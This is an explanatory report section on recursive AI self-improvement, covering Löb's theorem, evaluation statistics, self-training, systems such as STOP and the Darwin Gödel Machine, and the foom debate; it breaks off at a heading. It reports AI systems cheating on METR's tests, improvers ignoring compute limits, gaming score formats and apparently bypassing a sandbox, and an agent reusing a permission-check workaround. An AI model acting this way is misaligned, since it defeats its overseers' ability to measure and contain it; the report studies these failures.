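A system that requires proof has another difficulty when it builds a successor more capable than itself. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because if it could work them all out, it wouldn't need the successor. It has to approve the successor on general grounds, such as that the successor will take only actions it has proved safe.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goals. They called these agents "tiling" after the identical tiles that repeat across a floor. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle even to this limited kind of approval.

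Let $G$ be the statement that the successor's next action is safe. The parent can prove that the successor will act only if it has proved $G$. To conclude that the action really is safe, the parent also needs to know that if the successor can prove $G$, then $G$ is true. But the successor reasons from the same axioms as the parent, so this amounts to the parent vouching for its own proofs. Writing $\Box G$ for "this system can prove $G$", Löb's theorem is

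$$\text{if the system proves } \Box G \rightarrow G, \text{ then it proves } G.$$

A system can show that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove that statement directly. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a proof system being unable to trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". The parent would therefore have to prove that each action is safe, which is the work the successor was meant to do.

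A system that could prove "if $0=1$ is provable in this system, then $0=1$" could also prove that $0=1$ is not provable in it, and so that it is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem generalizes this to any statement $G$ that the system can't prove. The system also can't prove "if $G$ is provable in this system, then $G$".

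A system can verify a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own, but that successor can verify only a still weaker one. Each generation can therefore prove less than the one before, which makes this approach poorly suited to building increasingly capable machines.

Several proposals partly avoid the problem. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggests in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that the successor could be allowed to think but not act. A machine that rewrites itself might apply this idea by making some of its code unchangeable. A new version could then search for proofs better, while the old checker still decided which to accept. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and constructs two logics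 that avoid the obstacle.

Another option is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to an agent that reasons with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this with what they call mathematical sketches. They assume that the world rewards an agent only for what it does, not for how its code decides. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. But such an agent has to settle every future action in advance, which no capable agent could do in practice. For an agent that makes one decision at a time, they first assume that its separate choices already fit together well, then criticise this as a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and try others.

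These results are about whether an agent will keep its present way of making decisions, which matters for safety, but they don't help the agent discover a better learning algorithm. The obstacle also applies only to systems that require proof. If a new model reasons in much the same way as the old one but does better in tests, a laboratory can adopt it without proof, although there is no guarantee of how it will do on tasks the tests didn't cover.

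### How many tests a small gain needs

Suppose an agent solves about half of its tasks, and a change to its scaffold might raise that by one percentage point. The usual research standard is to test at 95% confidence and 80% power. This means that a change with no effect has a 5% chance of producing an apparent difference, while a real gain of the expected size has an 80% chance of being detected. The number of tasks needed for each version is roughly

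$$n \approx \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2},$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $d$ is the gain. The number 1.96 comes from the confidence level and 0.84 from the power. With $p=0.5$ and $d=0.01$, each version needs about 39,200 tasks. A five-point gain needs only about 1,600, because a gain five times as large takes a twenty-fifth of the tasks. With 100 tasks per version, the test can reliably detect only a gain of about 20 points.

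The tasks also have to be independent. Running the same 100 tasks 392 times shows how well each version does on those tasks, but is poor evidence about other tasks.

The system can save some work by giving both versions the same tasks. If a small edit changes the outcome on only 10% of them, fixing slightly more than it breaks, about 7,800 tasks are enough to detect a one-percentage-point gain. This is still a lot if each task takes an hour.

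Even a test that meets the research standard will accept many useless changes if good ones are rare. Suppose a system tests 1,000 changes, of which 10 would raise its score by one point and 990 would do nothing. It will detect about 8 of the good ones. The test will also give false alarms for about 5% of the useless ones, and half of those, about 25 changes, will look like improvements. About three-quarters of the changes the system adopts will therefore do nothing for its score. They might also do damage elsewhere. Yampolskiy points out that a general-purpose system can improve in one area while getting worse in another.

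### Picking the best of many

The errors get larger when a system tries many variants and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose it makes 100 variants of an agent that solves half its tasks, all exactly as capable as the original, and tests each on 100 tasks. Luck typically moves each score by about five points, so the highest score will be around 62%, an apparent gain of 12 points that is due entirely to luck.

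Suppose instead that the variants do differ, with true gains that typically vary by two points in either direction. The winner will appear 13 or 14 points better on average, but its true gain will average less than 2 points. The noise is much larger than the true differences, so luck mostly determines which variant wins.

Retesting the winner on tasks that played no part in choosing it gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate. Without that retest, an inflated score can also stop later progress. If the system records the winner's score as 62% when its true rate is 50%, a new variant with a true rate of 55% will beat the recorded score less than one time in ten. The system will reject most such improvements and appear to have run out of them.

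### Models that check their own work

A system could use fewer outside tests if it could judge its own answers. In 2024 Huang and colleagues reported that the language models of the time could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and often did worse after revising it. Zhang and colleagues summarise this work and also note that Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, stopped producing improvements after a few rounds.

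Revision can lower a model's score. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then reviews all its answers. It fixes 5 of the 20 wrong ones but changes 8 of the 80 right ones to wrong answers, so its score falls to 77. If an outside check had identified the wrong answers, the model would have revised only those and scored 85. Reviewing gets riskier as the model improves. If a model starts with 95 correct answers and still fixes a quarter of its mistakes, its score rises only if it spoils fewer than about one in 76 of its right answers.

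Language models can learn to correct themselves, and the 2024 result doesn't rule this out. That year, Qu and colleagues trained models to revise their failed attempts over several rounds. Developers have since trained reasoning models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, and these models often fix a mistaken step before answering. They can do this without outside feedback on each question, though they needed that feedback during training. Self-checking still isn't fully reliable. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues in which flawed reflection strengthened reasoning models' mistaken beliefs.

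### Training on one's own output

A system that trains on its own output can also lose abilities, even if each answer looks reasonable. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, gradually lose the variety of the original data. They call this model collapse.

When a model writes the training data for its successor, rare patterns are the most likely to disappear. If a model has learned that one chess game in a thousand uses an unusual opening, and it writes 1,000 games to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them includes the opening. The successor would then have no example to learn from and would be unlikely to pass the opening on. Even if the opening survives, it could be lost in the next generation.

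The simplest remedy is to keep the original games and add the new ones, so that every generation still trains on the opening. A system can also collect new data from outside, or use an outside check to remove faulty examples. These remedies help, but they don't make generated data as good as the original. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a tiny share of generated data could stop a model from improving as its training set grew.

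AlphaZero learned chess from its own games without collapsing in this way. It generated the moves itself, but the rules determined who had won, so each game gave it information it didn't already have.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A change can also raise a score by exploiting the evaluator, which is a harder problem than noise because more tests of the same kind won't reveal it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way round a permission check. If the evaluator rewards only finished tasks, the agent gets a high score, saves the workaround as a reusable skill and applies it to later work. A model trained on that work may then learn the workaround too.

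This can happen even when the evaluator never changes. If the evaluator also changes, for example because the system trains it on outputs it has already approved, its blind spots may get worse with each round. After H59, Lenat put part of Eurisko's code out of reach of its heuristics. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for any program that can rewrite all of its own code. Such a program can also remove its safeguards, so the only secure place for an evaluator is outside the program.

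Keeping the evaluator separate isn't always enough. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

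METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as using bugs in the test environment or strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted such attempts.

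| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Each way of counting the cheating attempts has a drawback. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes measures the model's skill at exploiting the test along with its skill at programming. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

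A self-improvement loop that counted every pass as a success could make the same mistake automatically. If one version of an agent did not cheat, and the next cheated as often as GPT-5.6 Sol but was no better at programming, the loop would record a large improvement and build on the cheating version.

Penalising cheating helps only when the evaluator detects it. A loop that rejects every version caught cheating will keep the honest versions, along with any that cheat undetected. For a similar reason, METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and says it might become more concerned if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

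### Why mathematics and code are easier

Self-improvement has worked best in mathematics and programming, largely because checking an answer in those fields can be much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can quickly check that 83 times 97 is 8,051. A proof-checking program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof that took months to find, and a computer can run a new program and time it.

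A reliable check lets a system benefit from many attempts even when most of them fail. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts. In 300 attempts it has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, the model would have no good way to pick out the three or so proofs that work. Selecting from many attempts doesn't overstate the result here, because a valid proof will still be valid when it is checked again. The system can then train on the proofs that passed, which gives it feedback it could not have produced by judging its own work.

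Tests are a less reliable check on code than a proof checker is on a formal proof, because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, as METR's results show. But a proof checker can confirm only that a proof is valid, not that the theorem means what its author intended. Many other tasks have no comparable check. A business plan, for example, may take years to succeed or fail, and even then the result may depend on luck.

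Checking a proof is much easier than checking whether a new training method has made a system better at learning mathematics. The system has to train models with the old method and the new one, then compare what they have learned. Each training run counts as a single trial, and results vary from run to run. By the same statistical standard as before, detecting a gain as large as the typical variation between runs takes about 16 runs with each method, and detecting a gain half that size takes about 63. Few developers could afford to train a leading model that many times to test one idea, so they usually have to rely on smaller models.

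## Programs that rewrite their own improvement procedure

Most programs that improve themselves today edit their scaffolds rather than their training methods, because testing a scaffold change takes much less compute than comparing training methods. Many raise their scores this way, but to be recursive, a program must also make changes that improve its later changes.

Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels of self-modification in software. At the first, a program changes its own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. At the second, it gets better at its tasks, but the method that finds the improvements stays the same. At the third, it replaces its own algorithm more than once, and each version is better at optimizing the next. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software at the third level.

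A compiler that optimizes its own code shows how the second level stops producing gains. Yampolskiy suggests that the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that after a few more passes the gain would be zero. A compiler changes how fast a program runs but preserves what it does, so the new compiler runs faster but has no optimizations that the old one lacked.

He adds that a truly recursive system should, in theory, avoid diminishing returns and make larger improvements over time. This condition is too strict for a definition, because a program could get better at finding improvements while the remaining ones got harder to find.

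### What present systems can change

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, who proposed the introspection threshold, sort current systems by the layer they modify. Some revise the prompt, as when a model criticises its own answer and tries again. Others add to a memory of notes, skills or tools. A third group changes the weights, as GENOME does by applying evolutionary methods to a small set of add-on weights. The last group rewrites the scaffold. The three researchers place nearly all of these systems at Yampolskiy's second level and say that no deployed system has convincingly reached the third.

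Which layer of itself an agent edits doesn't determine whether the edit makes it better at improving itself. An agent could rewrite its whole scaffold and be no better at rewriting scaffolds, while another might save a single note, such as "test each edit on a small case first", that improves every later edit.

### A test for a better improver

A rising score can't show whether a system is recursive, because a fixed improver can also raise a score round after round. A more direct test is to give the first and last versions of the improver the same new job and the same budget, and compare how much each one gains. If an improver $I$ starts from a program $s$, has a budget $B$, and $u$ is the score on the new task, its gain is

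$$G(I) = u(I(s,B)) - u(s).$$

The last version passes if its gain is reliably larger than the first version's. Both must use the same language model, and the new task must have played no part in selecting the last version. The budget should be set in money or computing rather than rounds, because a later version may do much more work in each round. The test can be fair for a program because the first version still exists, whereas a person who changes how she studies chess can't learn the same opening again by her old method.

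A pass shows that the improver has improved, but the next improvement might still be smaller. The recursive argument also depends on the improver getting better at improving improvers, which is different from getting better at improving other programs.

### STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran an early version of this test. Their seed improver is a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of some other program, scores them, and returns the best. STOP then applies the improver to itself:

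1. Score the current improver by using it on a set of practice tasks and averaging the results.
2. Give the improver its own code as the program to improve, with that average as the score to raise.
3. Replace the improver with the best version it returns, and repeat.

The language model, practice tasks and scoring stayed fixed. The main practice task was to find a hidden pattern in strings of ten bits, using training examples that included some wrong labels. With OpenAI's GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61%, and the average score on fresh examples rose over one to three rounds, although individual runs sometimes got worse along the way. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. With the open model Mixtral, the average also fell, but more slowly.

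The researchers then chose one of the better improvers produced after four rounds in the GPT-4 runs and compared it with the seed improver on five tasks new to both.

| New task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
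| Satisfying a list of logical conditions | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network to cut the most links | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit-string task with correct labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved improver gained more than the original on all five tasks, so STOP passes the test for improving other programs. Zelikman and colleagues picked a good run, so this result shows what the method can produce but may not be typical.

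Some of the gain may also happen only once. The seed gets a set of candidates from the model and keeps the best. One improved version, from a ten-round run, works in rounds, keeps its three best solutions, and varies how unusual the model's suggestions are. An improver gets better by using more of its allowed model calls, but it can't improve further this way once it uses them all.

The table also doesn't show that the improved version was better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver can get better at the practice tasks without getting better at improving itself. They say STOP isn't full recursive self-improvement, because it never changes the language model. They don't give a total cost in dollars, but a run of STOP costs far more than using the improver it produces, because every candidate improver has to run on all the practice tasks before it gets a score.

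STOP also produced improvers that got round its limits. When the researchers did not strictly enforce the limit on model calls, improvers that ignored it scored higher, so the loop selected them. One revision returned its answers in an unexpected format and was scored at over 1,000% accuracy. In a separate check of 10,000 proposed improvers, 0.42% of those written by GPT-4 included code that appeared to bypass the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them. Adding a warning did not reduce this rate.

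### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only after a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a coding benchmark and kept an archive of earlier versions. They started with one simple agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. Pick a parent from the archive.
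2. Give another model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. The model proposes one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and give the strongest agents another 140.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

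The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of an untried agent that solves only 20%. The system therefore keeps returning to mediocre agents, in case one of them leads somewhere. The ancestors of the best agent included two that had scored below their own parents.

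Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or roughly $730 per percentage point. Most of the money probably went on testing, since about 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, and testing them on 60 tasks each, at $350 per agent, would come to over $14,000.

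Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with one part changed. These scores are on the tasks used during the runs.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

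The second row matters most for recursion because it shows a version in which agents still accumulate improvements, but the original agent makes all of them. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain did not require a better improver. The other 11 points are evidence that later agents were better at editing agents than the first.

That evidence is suggestive but not strong. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report one SWE-bench run of each version. The version with a fixed improver cost about $10,000, and the full system cost more than twice as much. With the same budget, the fixed improver could have run for many more iterations, though its progress had already slowed.

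The share of new agents that could still edit code gives some indication of the quality of the edits. It was 51.3% for the full system, and 32.5% both when the original agent made every edit and when agents edited themselves without an archive. Letting an agent rewrite itself apparently helped only when the system could go back to earlier versions after a bad change.

The language model, the archive rules, the method for choosing parents and the tests all stayed fixed. The human-written step that turns a failed task into a proposed improvement also stayed fixed, so the system could make its agents better at carrying out a proposal but not at deciding what to propose. Agents ran in sandboxes with time limits, and the researchers recorded every change.

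### Running the test on a new subject

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and the other edits the whole program, including itself. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents remain fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups hyperagents with Gödel Agent, which can also edit its own modification procedure. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent does this by replacing parts of its program while it runs.

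Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first ran hyperagents for 100 iterations on two tasks: predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. They then froze the evolved improvers and tested them on a new task, giving them 50 iterations to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. For comparison, they ran the same test on the original improver and on agents from a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the two earlier tasks.

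The evolved hyperagents produced graders whose agreement with human experts rose from zero to 63%. After 50 iterations, the median result was still zero for both the original improver and the agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each median comes from five runs. When the researchers transferred only the part that does the editing, the gain was 62 points, so nearly all the benefit came from the improver.

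This is the clearest pass by any of these systems, but the 63-point gap is misleading. The starting grader scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, even though its underlying language model may have been able to grade some solutions. Much of the gain could therefore come from fixing the format. A better test would start from a grader that already works.

Two other results suggest a smaller advantage. The original hyperagent, when it could rewrite itself as it went, reached 61% after 200 iterations. Hyperagents that started with the evolved improvements reached 64%, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another run, an evolved improver raised the accuracy of a strong human-designed grader from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark. In coding, hyperagents did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that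 their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

The improvers learned to record how each version had performed and to save notes for later versions. According to one note, version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but rejected too many, version 64 was better balanced, and a later change had overcorrected. Aisa, Yudkowsky's imaginary AI, was supposed to learn about itself in much the same way. The hyperagent did not need to understand its language model's weights to do any of this.

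### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents mainly by their own scores, but an agent that solves many tasks may be a poor starting point for further changes. Wang and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as rating each agent by clade metaproductivity, a measure that combines the results of the agent's whole clade (a biology term for an ancestor and all its descendants).

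Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks, but its clade has solved 80 of 200. Agent B solves 40%, but its clade has solved 110 of 200. Selection by individual score would choose A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would nearly always choose B.

The system chooses which clade to expand by Thompson sampling. For each clade, it keeps a probability distribution over the true success rate, and this distribution narrows as results come in. It draws one number at random from each distribution and expands the clade with the highest draw. A new clade with three successes in four attempts would often have the highest draw, because its true rate could be very high. After a hundred attempts, its distribution would be much narrower.

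Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so a real system has to estimate it from those it has already produced.

The measure is closer than an agent's own score to what recursion requires, but it differs from the plain test. An excellent agent whose descendants are copies of it would have a high clade score without improving anything. Subtracting the starting agent's score would correct for this.

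*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) also changes the evaluator, which earlier systems kept fixed. The evaluators evolve along with the agents, but they stay the same within each period, called an epoch, so that the system can compare agents fairly. On two coding benchmarks, agents evolved this way beat a baseline that combined the Huxley approach with hyperagents. The method also let agents improve at writing papers and proofs, which no fixed benchmark could score directly.

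This could delay the point at which agents exhaust a test, but it makes progress harder to measure. A score of 70% from this month's evaluator may not reflect better performance than 60% from last month's. To show that the improver had improved, the researchers would need to test its first and last versions on a new task, using an evaluator that played no part in the run.

### Improvement procedures written as skills

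Other systems from 2026 store the improvement procedure as a skill, a folder of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load when needed. In *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026), a task skill contains instructions for doing a job, and a meta-skill guides the five agents that analyse failures and revise those instructions. These agents also rewrite the meta-skill, but less often. The paper defines "meta-productivity" as the rate at which a branch produces stronger descendants under its current meta-skill, which is close to what the plain test measures.

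Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, point out that people still fixed the roles of those five agents and how they connect, and that each meta-skill works only with the task skill it evolved alongside. In their own system, a single agent follows a meta-skill that it can revise completely, including the steps for proposing and choosing changes. The agent scores a meta-skill $m$ by the average gain it produces on a set $Q$ of practice jobs:

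$$S(m;Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} g(m,q),$$

where $g(m,q)$ is how much the task skill for job $q$ improves, within a set budget, when the agent follows $m$. This builds the plain test into the selection itself. The agent can't edit the scoring, and a separate reviewer has to approve each change.

The agent then used the refined meta-skill with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to write skills for 83 tasks, with at most four candidate versions of each. The resulting agents passed 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.9% without the meta-skill's self-improvement and 56.4% with skills written by people.

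Comparing 60.7% with 55.9% is a sensible version of the plain test, because both meta-skills were used on tasks from outside the practice set. The refined one scored 4.8 points higher, equivalent to about four of the 83 tasks. That is a modest gain for a first cycle, and it doesn't show whether the refined meta-skill could produce a second improvement as large.

### Learning rules found by machine

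Other research aims to find a better learning rule, the procedure that changes a network's weights in response to experience. This is closer to what this report means by learning ability. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a machine had discovered a rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

People usually write such rules as equations. Here, a second neural network served as the rule. It looked at what an agent had done, predicted and received, and determined how the agent should change its behaviour and its predictions. The search worked in two nested loops:

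1. Many agents learned to play Atari video games, all using the current rule.
2. An outer procedure calculated how small changes to the rule would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusted the rule accordingly.

The discovered rule outperformed the leading human-designed rules on the Atari games. It also worked well on other games that were not used in the search, and a version discovered with a wider variety of environments generalized better to new ones.

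The rule therefore passes a version of the plain test for learning, since agents using it learned new games well. But learning a game is a different task from finding a learning rule. People designed the outer procedure, which stayed fixed, so the discovered rule did not help to find its successor. By Yampolskiy's definition this is the second level, even though the improvement is more fundamental than any change to a scaffold.

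A learned optimizer, a network that adjusts other networks' weights, can close that loop by helping to train itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention work from 2021 in which Metz and colleagues did this. A better optimizer then also becomes a better tool for improving optimizers. The task is still narrow, and the designers still decide what counts as better.

### Do these loops always level off?

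Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". A fair amount of evidence supports this. Yampolskiy's compiler gains almost nothing after a few passes, and the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed improver slowed down early. Hyperagents reached similar scores on mathematics grading whether or not they started with evolved improvements.

But "consistently" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The full Darwin Gödel Machine stopped after 80 iterations because the experiment ended, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues call it an open question whether a longer run would keep improving. A benchmark score can also level off because it can't exceed 100%, or because the last few tasks are unusually hard or have faulty answers. Repeating the plain test on new tasks would show whether the improver itself had stopped getting better, but none of these papers reports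 such a series.

The main reply is that these experiments held the language model fixed. The model writes every edit and carries out most of each task, so a scaffold can only make better use of abilities the model already has. STOP's results fit this explanation, since the same loop improved performance with GPT-4 and reduced it with GPT-3.5. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a similar effect when they put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best agent from their SWE-bench run. The agent's score rose from 50% to 59.5%, while the original simple agent scored only 19% with that model. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent was only just over one point ahead of the original after being switched to other models.

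*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a formal version of the reply. If the language model, the available data and the feedback are all fixed, one unchanging program with access to them could simulate everything the self-editing system will ever do. Rewriting the improver therefore can't make possible any task that was impossible in principle before. This is correct but has little bearing on practical progress. An ordinary computer can already run any program, given enough time and memory, and the argument doesn't limit how much faster or more reliable a system could become.

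The fixed model might explain why these loops level off, but that doesn't show that they would continue if the model could change. This explanation also weakens the argument for a takeoff. If a scaffold stops improving until a company trains a better model, most of the later progress comes from the company's research and computing, with the loop adding to it. The better model would count as the system's own improvement only if it came from changes the system found.

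Tao and colleagues cite a 2026 system by Tan and colleagues that updates its data, scaffold and model together. Zhang, Hu and colleagues wanted their agents to rewrite the scripts that train the language model, but left this out because the training would take too much computing. Testing the improver would also take much more computing, since each version would have to train a model before anyone could measure its gain.

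## The dispute over a sudden, local takeoff

None of these programs has improved its own language model enough to show where such a loop would lead, so people have had to argue about that from theory and history. The best-known argument took place on a blog in late 2008, between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts.

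Yudkowsky and Hanson used "foom", the sound of something bursting into flame, for a takeoff that is both fast and local. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours and "local" to mean that one AI would leave the rest of the world far behind. Most of his critics doubted the speed, but Hanson mainly doubted that the takeoff would be local.

### Progress through an unchanging brain

Yudkowsky divides the work behind any invention into layers. Natural selection shaped the human brain, and the brain's circuitry does the thinking. People use that circuitry to develop methods, such as testing ideas by experiment. They use the methods to acquire knowledge, such as the laws of gravity, and use the knowledge to make objects, such as bridges.

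In Yudkowsky's model, the upper layers feed back into one another, but the brain's basic circuitry stays the same, as in his earlier account of weak self-improvement. In his view, natural selection worked at a roughly constant rate and improved brains steadily, or slightly faster over time. Brains that stayed roughly constant then produced exponential growth in technology and wealth. He was less sure that knowledge had grown exponentially, because it is hard to say what that would mean.

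An AI could connect the top layer to the bottom one. A chess program it writes is just another object, but if it designs a better way to store and retrieve memories than the one it uses, it can adopt the new method and think better from then on.

Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to reinvesting interest. If a $100 bond pays $10 a year, an owner who spends each payment receives $100 over ten years, while one who puts each payment into more bonds on the same terms gains about $159, and the gap keeps widening. He thought people who extrapolated from past growth were wrong to project a process without this feedback onto one that had it.

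A reader asked how the AI would know that a new memory system was better, since the new system might store things faster but retrieve them less accurately. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and which other tasks depended on it. He conceded that if the AI lacked this knowledge, its programmers would do most of the work. So the argument applies only to an AI that already has a good self-model and a good evaluator.

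Yudkowsky concluded that such a loop would almost certainly either stall or explode. Each layer amplifies changes in the layers below it, so small differences in the returns grow large once the loop closes. For people to be able to follow the pace of progress, the returns would have to diminish at just the right rate, which he called a narrow "keyhole". He still expected a young AI to stall without its programmers' help.

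### Fermi's pile

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky compares a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. $k$ is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Fermi calculated that $k$ would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile.

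On 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place, the team withdrew a neutron-absorbing control rod in steps. After each step, the radiation rose and then levelled off. In the afternoon Fermi ordered them to pull the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It did, with $k$ at 1.0006 and the intensity doubling every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or an increase of about 16,000 times.

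The same sum explains both the levelling off and the climb. Suppose each improvement an AI makes leads to $k$ more of equal size. Those lead to $k^2$ more, and so on, so for $k$ below 1 the total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

If $k$ is 0.5, the total is 2, so the AI doubles the value of any improvement its programmers make. The total is 10 if $k$ is 0.9, and about 1,667 if $k$ is 0.9994. If $k$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. At exactly 1, each round adds as much as the last, so progress is steady, while above 1 the rounds keep getting larger.

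Yudkowsky's example of a weak loop is a compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every optimization, so a faster version can try more. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, he reckons the second brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. This is the same sum with $k = 0.2$.

But $k$ doesn't determine how long each round takes. With $k$ at 1.0006, the rate takes about 1,156 rounds to double. In Fermi's pile, those rounds took two minutes, or about a tenth of a second each. If an AI had the same $k$ but needed a three-month training run for every round, doubling would take about 290 years. If $k$ were 2, it would take three months. A loop can therefore be well past the threshold and still run at almost any speed, including one slow enough for people to follow.

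A serious problem for the keyhole argument is that a loop that doesn't fade isn't necessarily fast. The sum supports a sharp division only between loops that fade and loops that don't. Several readers made related objections in 2008. One pointed out that an equation for compound growth works with any growth rate, so it contains no keyhole. Another objected that Yudkowsky was confident about which courses a takeoff was unlikely to take, even though he had said nobody could calculate its course.

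Yudkowsky replied that predicting exactly what will happen is different from predicting that a particular outcome is unlikely. An astronomer who doesn't know exactly where an asteroid will go can still say that it is unlikely to hit the Earth, because the Earth is a small target. Similarly, he argued, an AI is unlikely to progress at human speed, because human speeds are a small part of the possible range. That would be a good argument if the AI's speed were equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. But as one reader pointed out, people do all the early work on an AI, so its progress starts at human speed. It could speed up later, but it would have to pass through the speeds in between, and the argument doesn't show how long that would take.

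Yudkowsky acknowledged that the comparison has limits. Neutrons can split one atom after another in the same way, but an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. It has to find a new one each time, so $k$ would be at best an average over very different improvements. Fermi could predict what the 57th layer would do because he knew $k$, but Yudkowsky did not claim to know its value for an AI.

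### What could push an AI past the threshold

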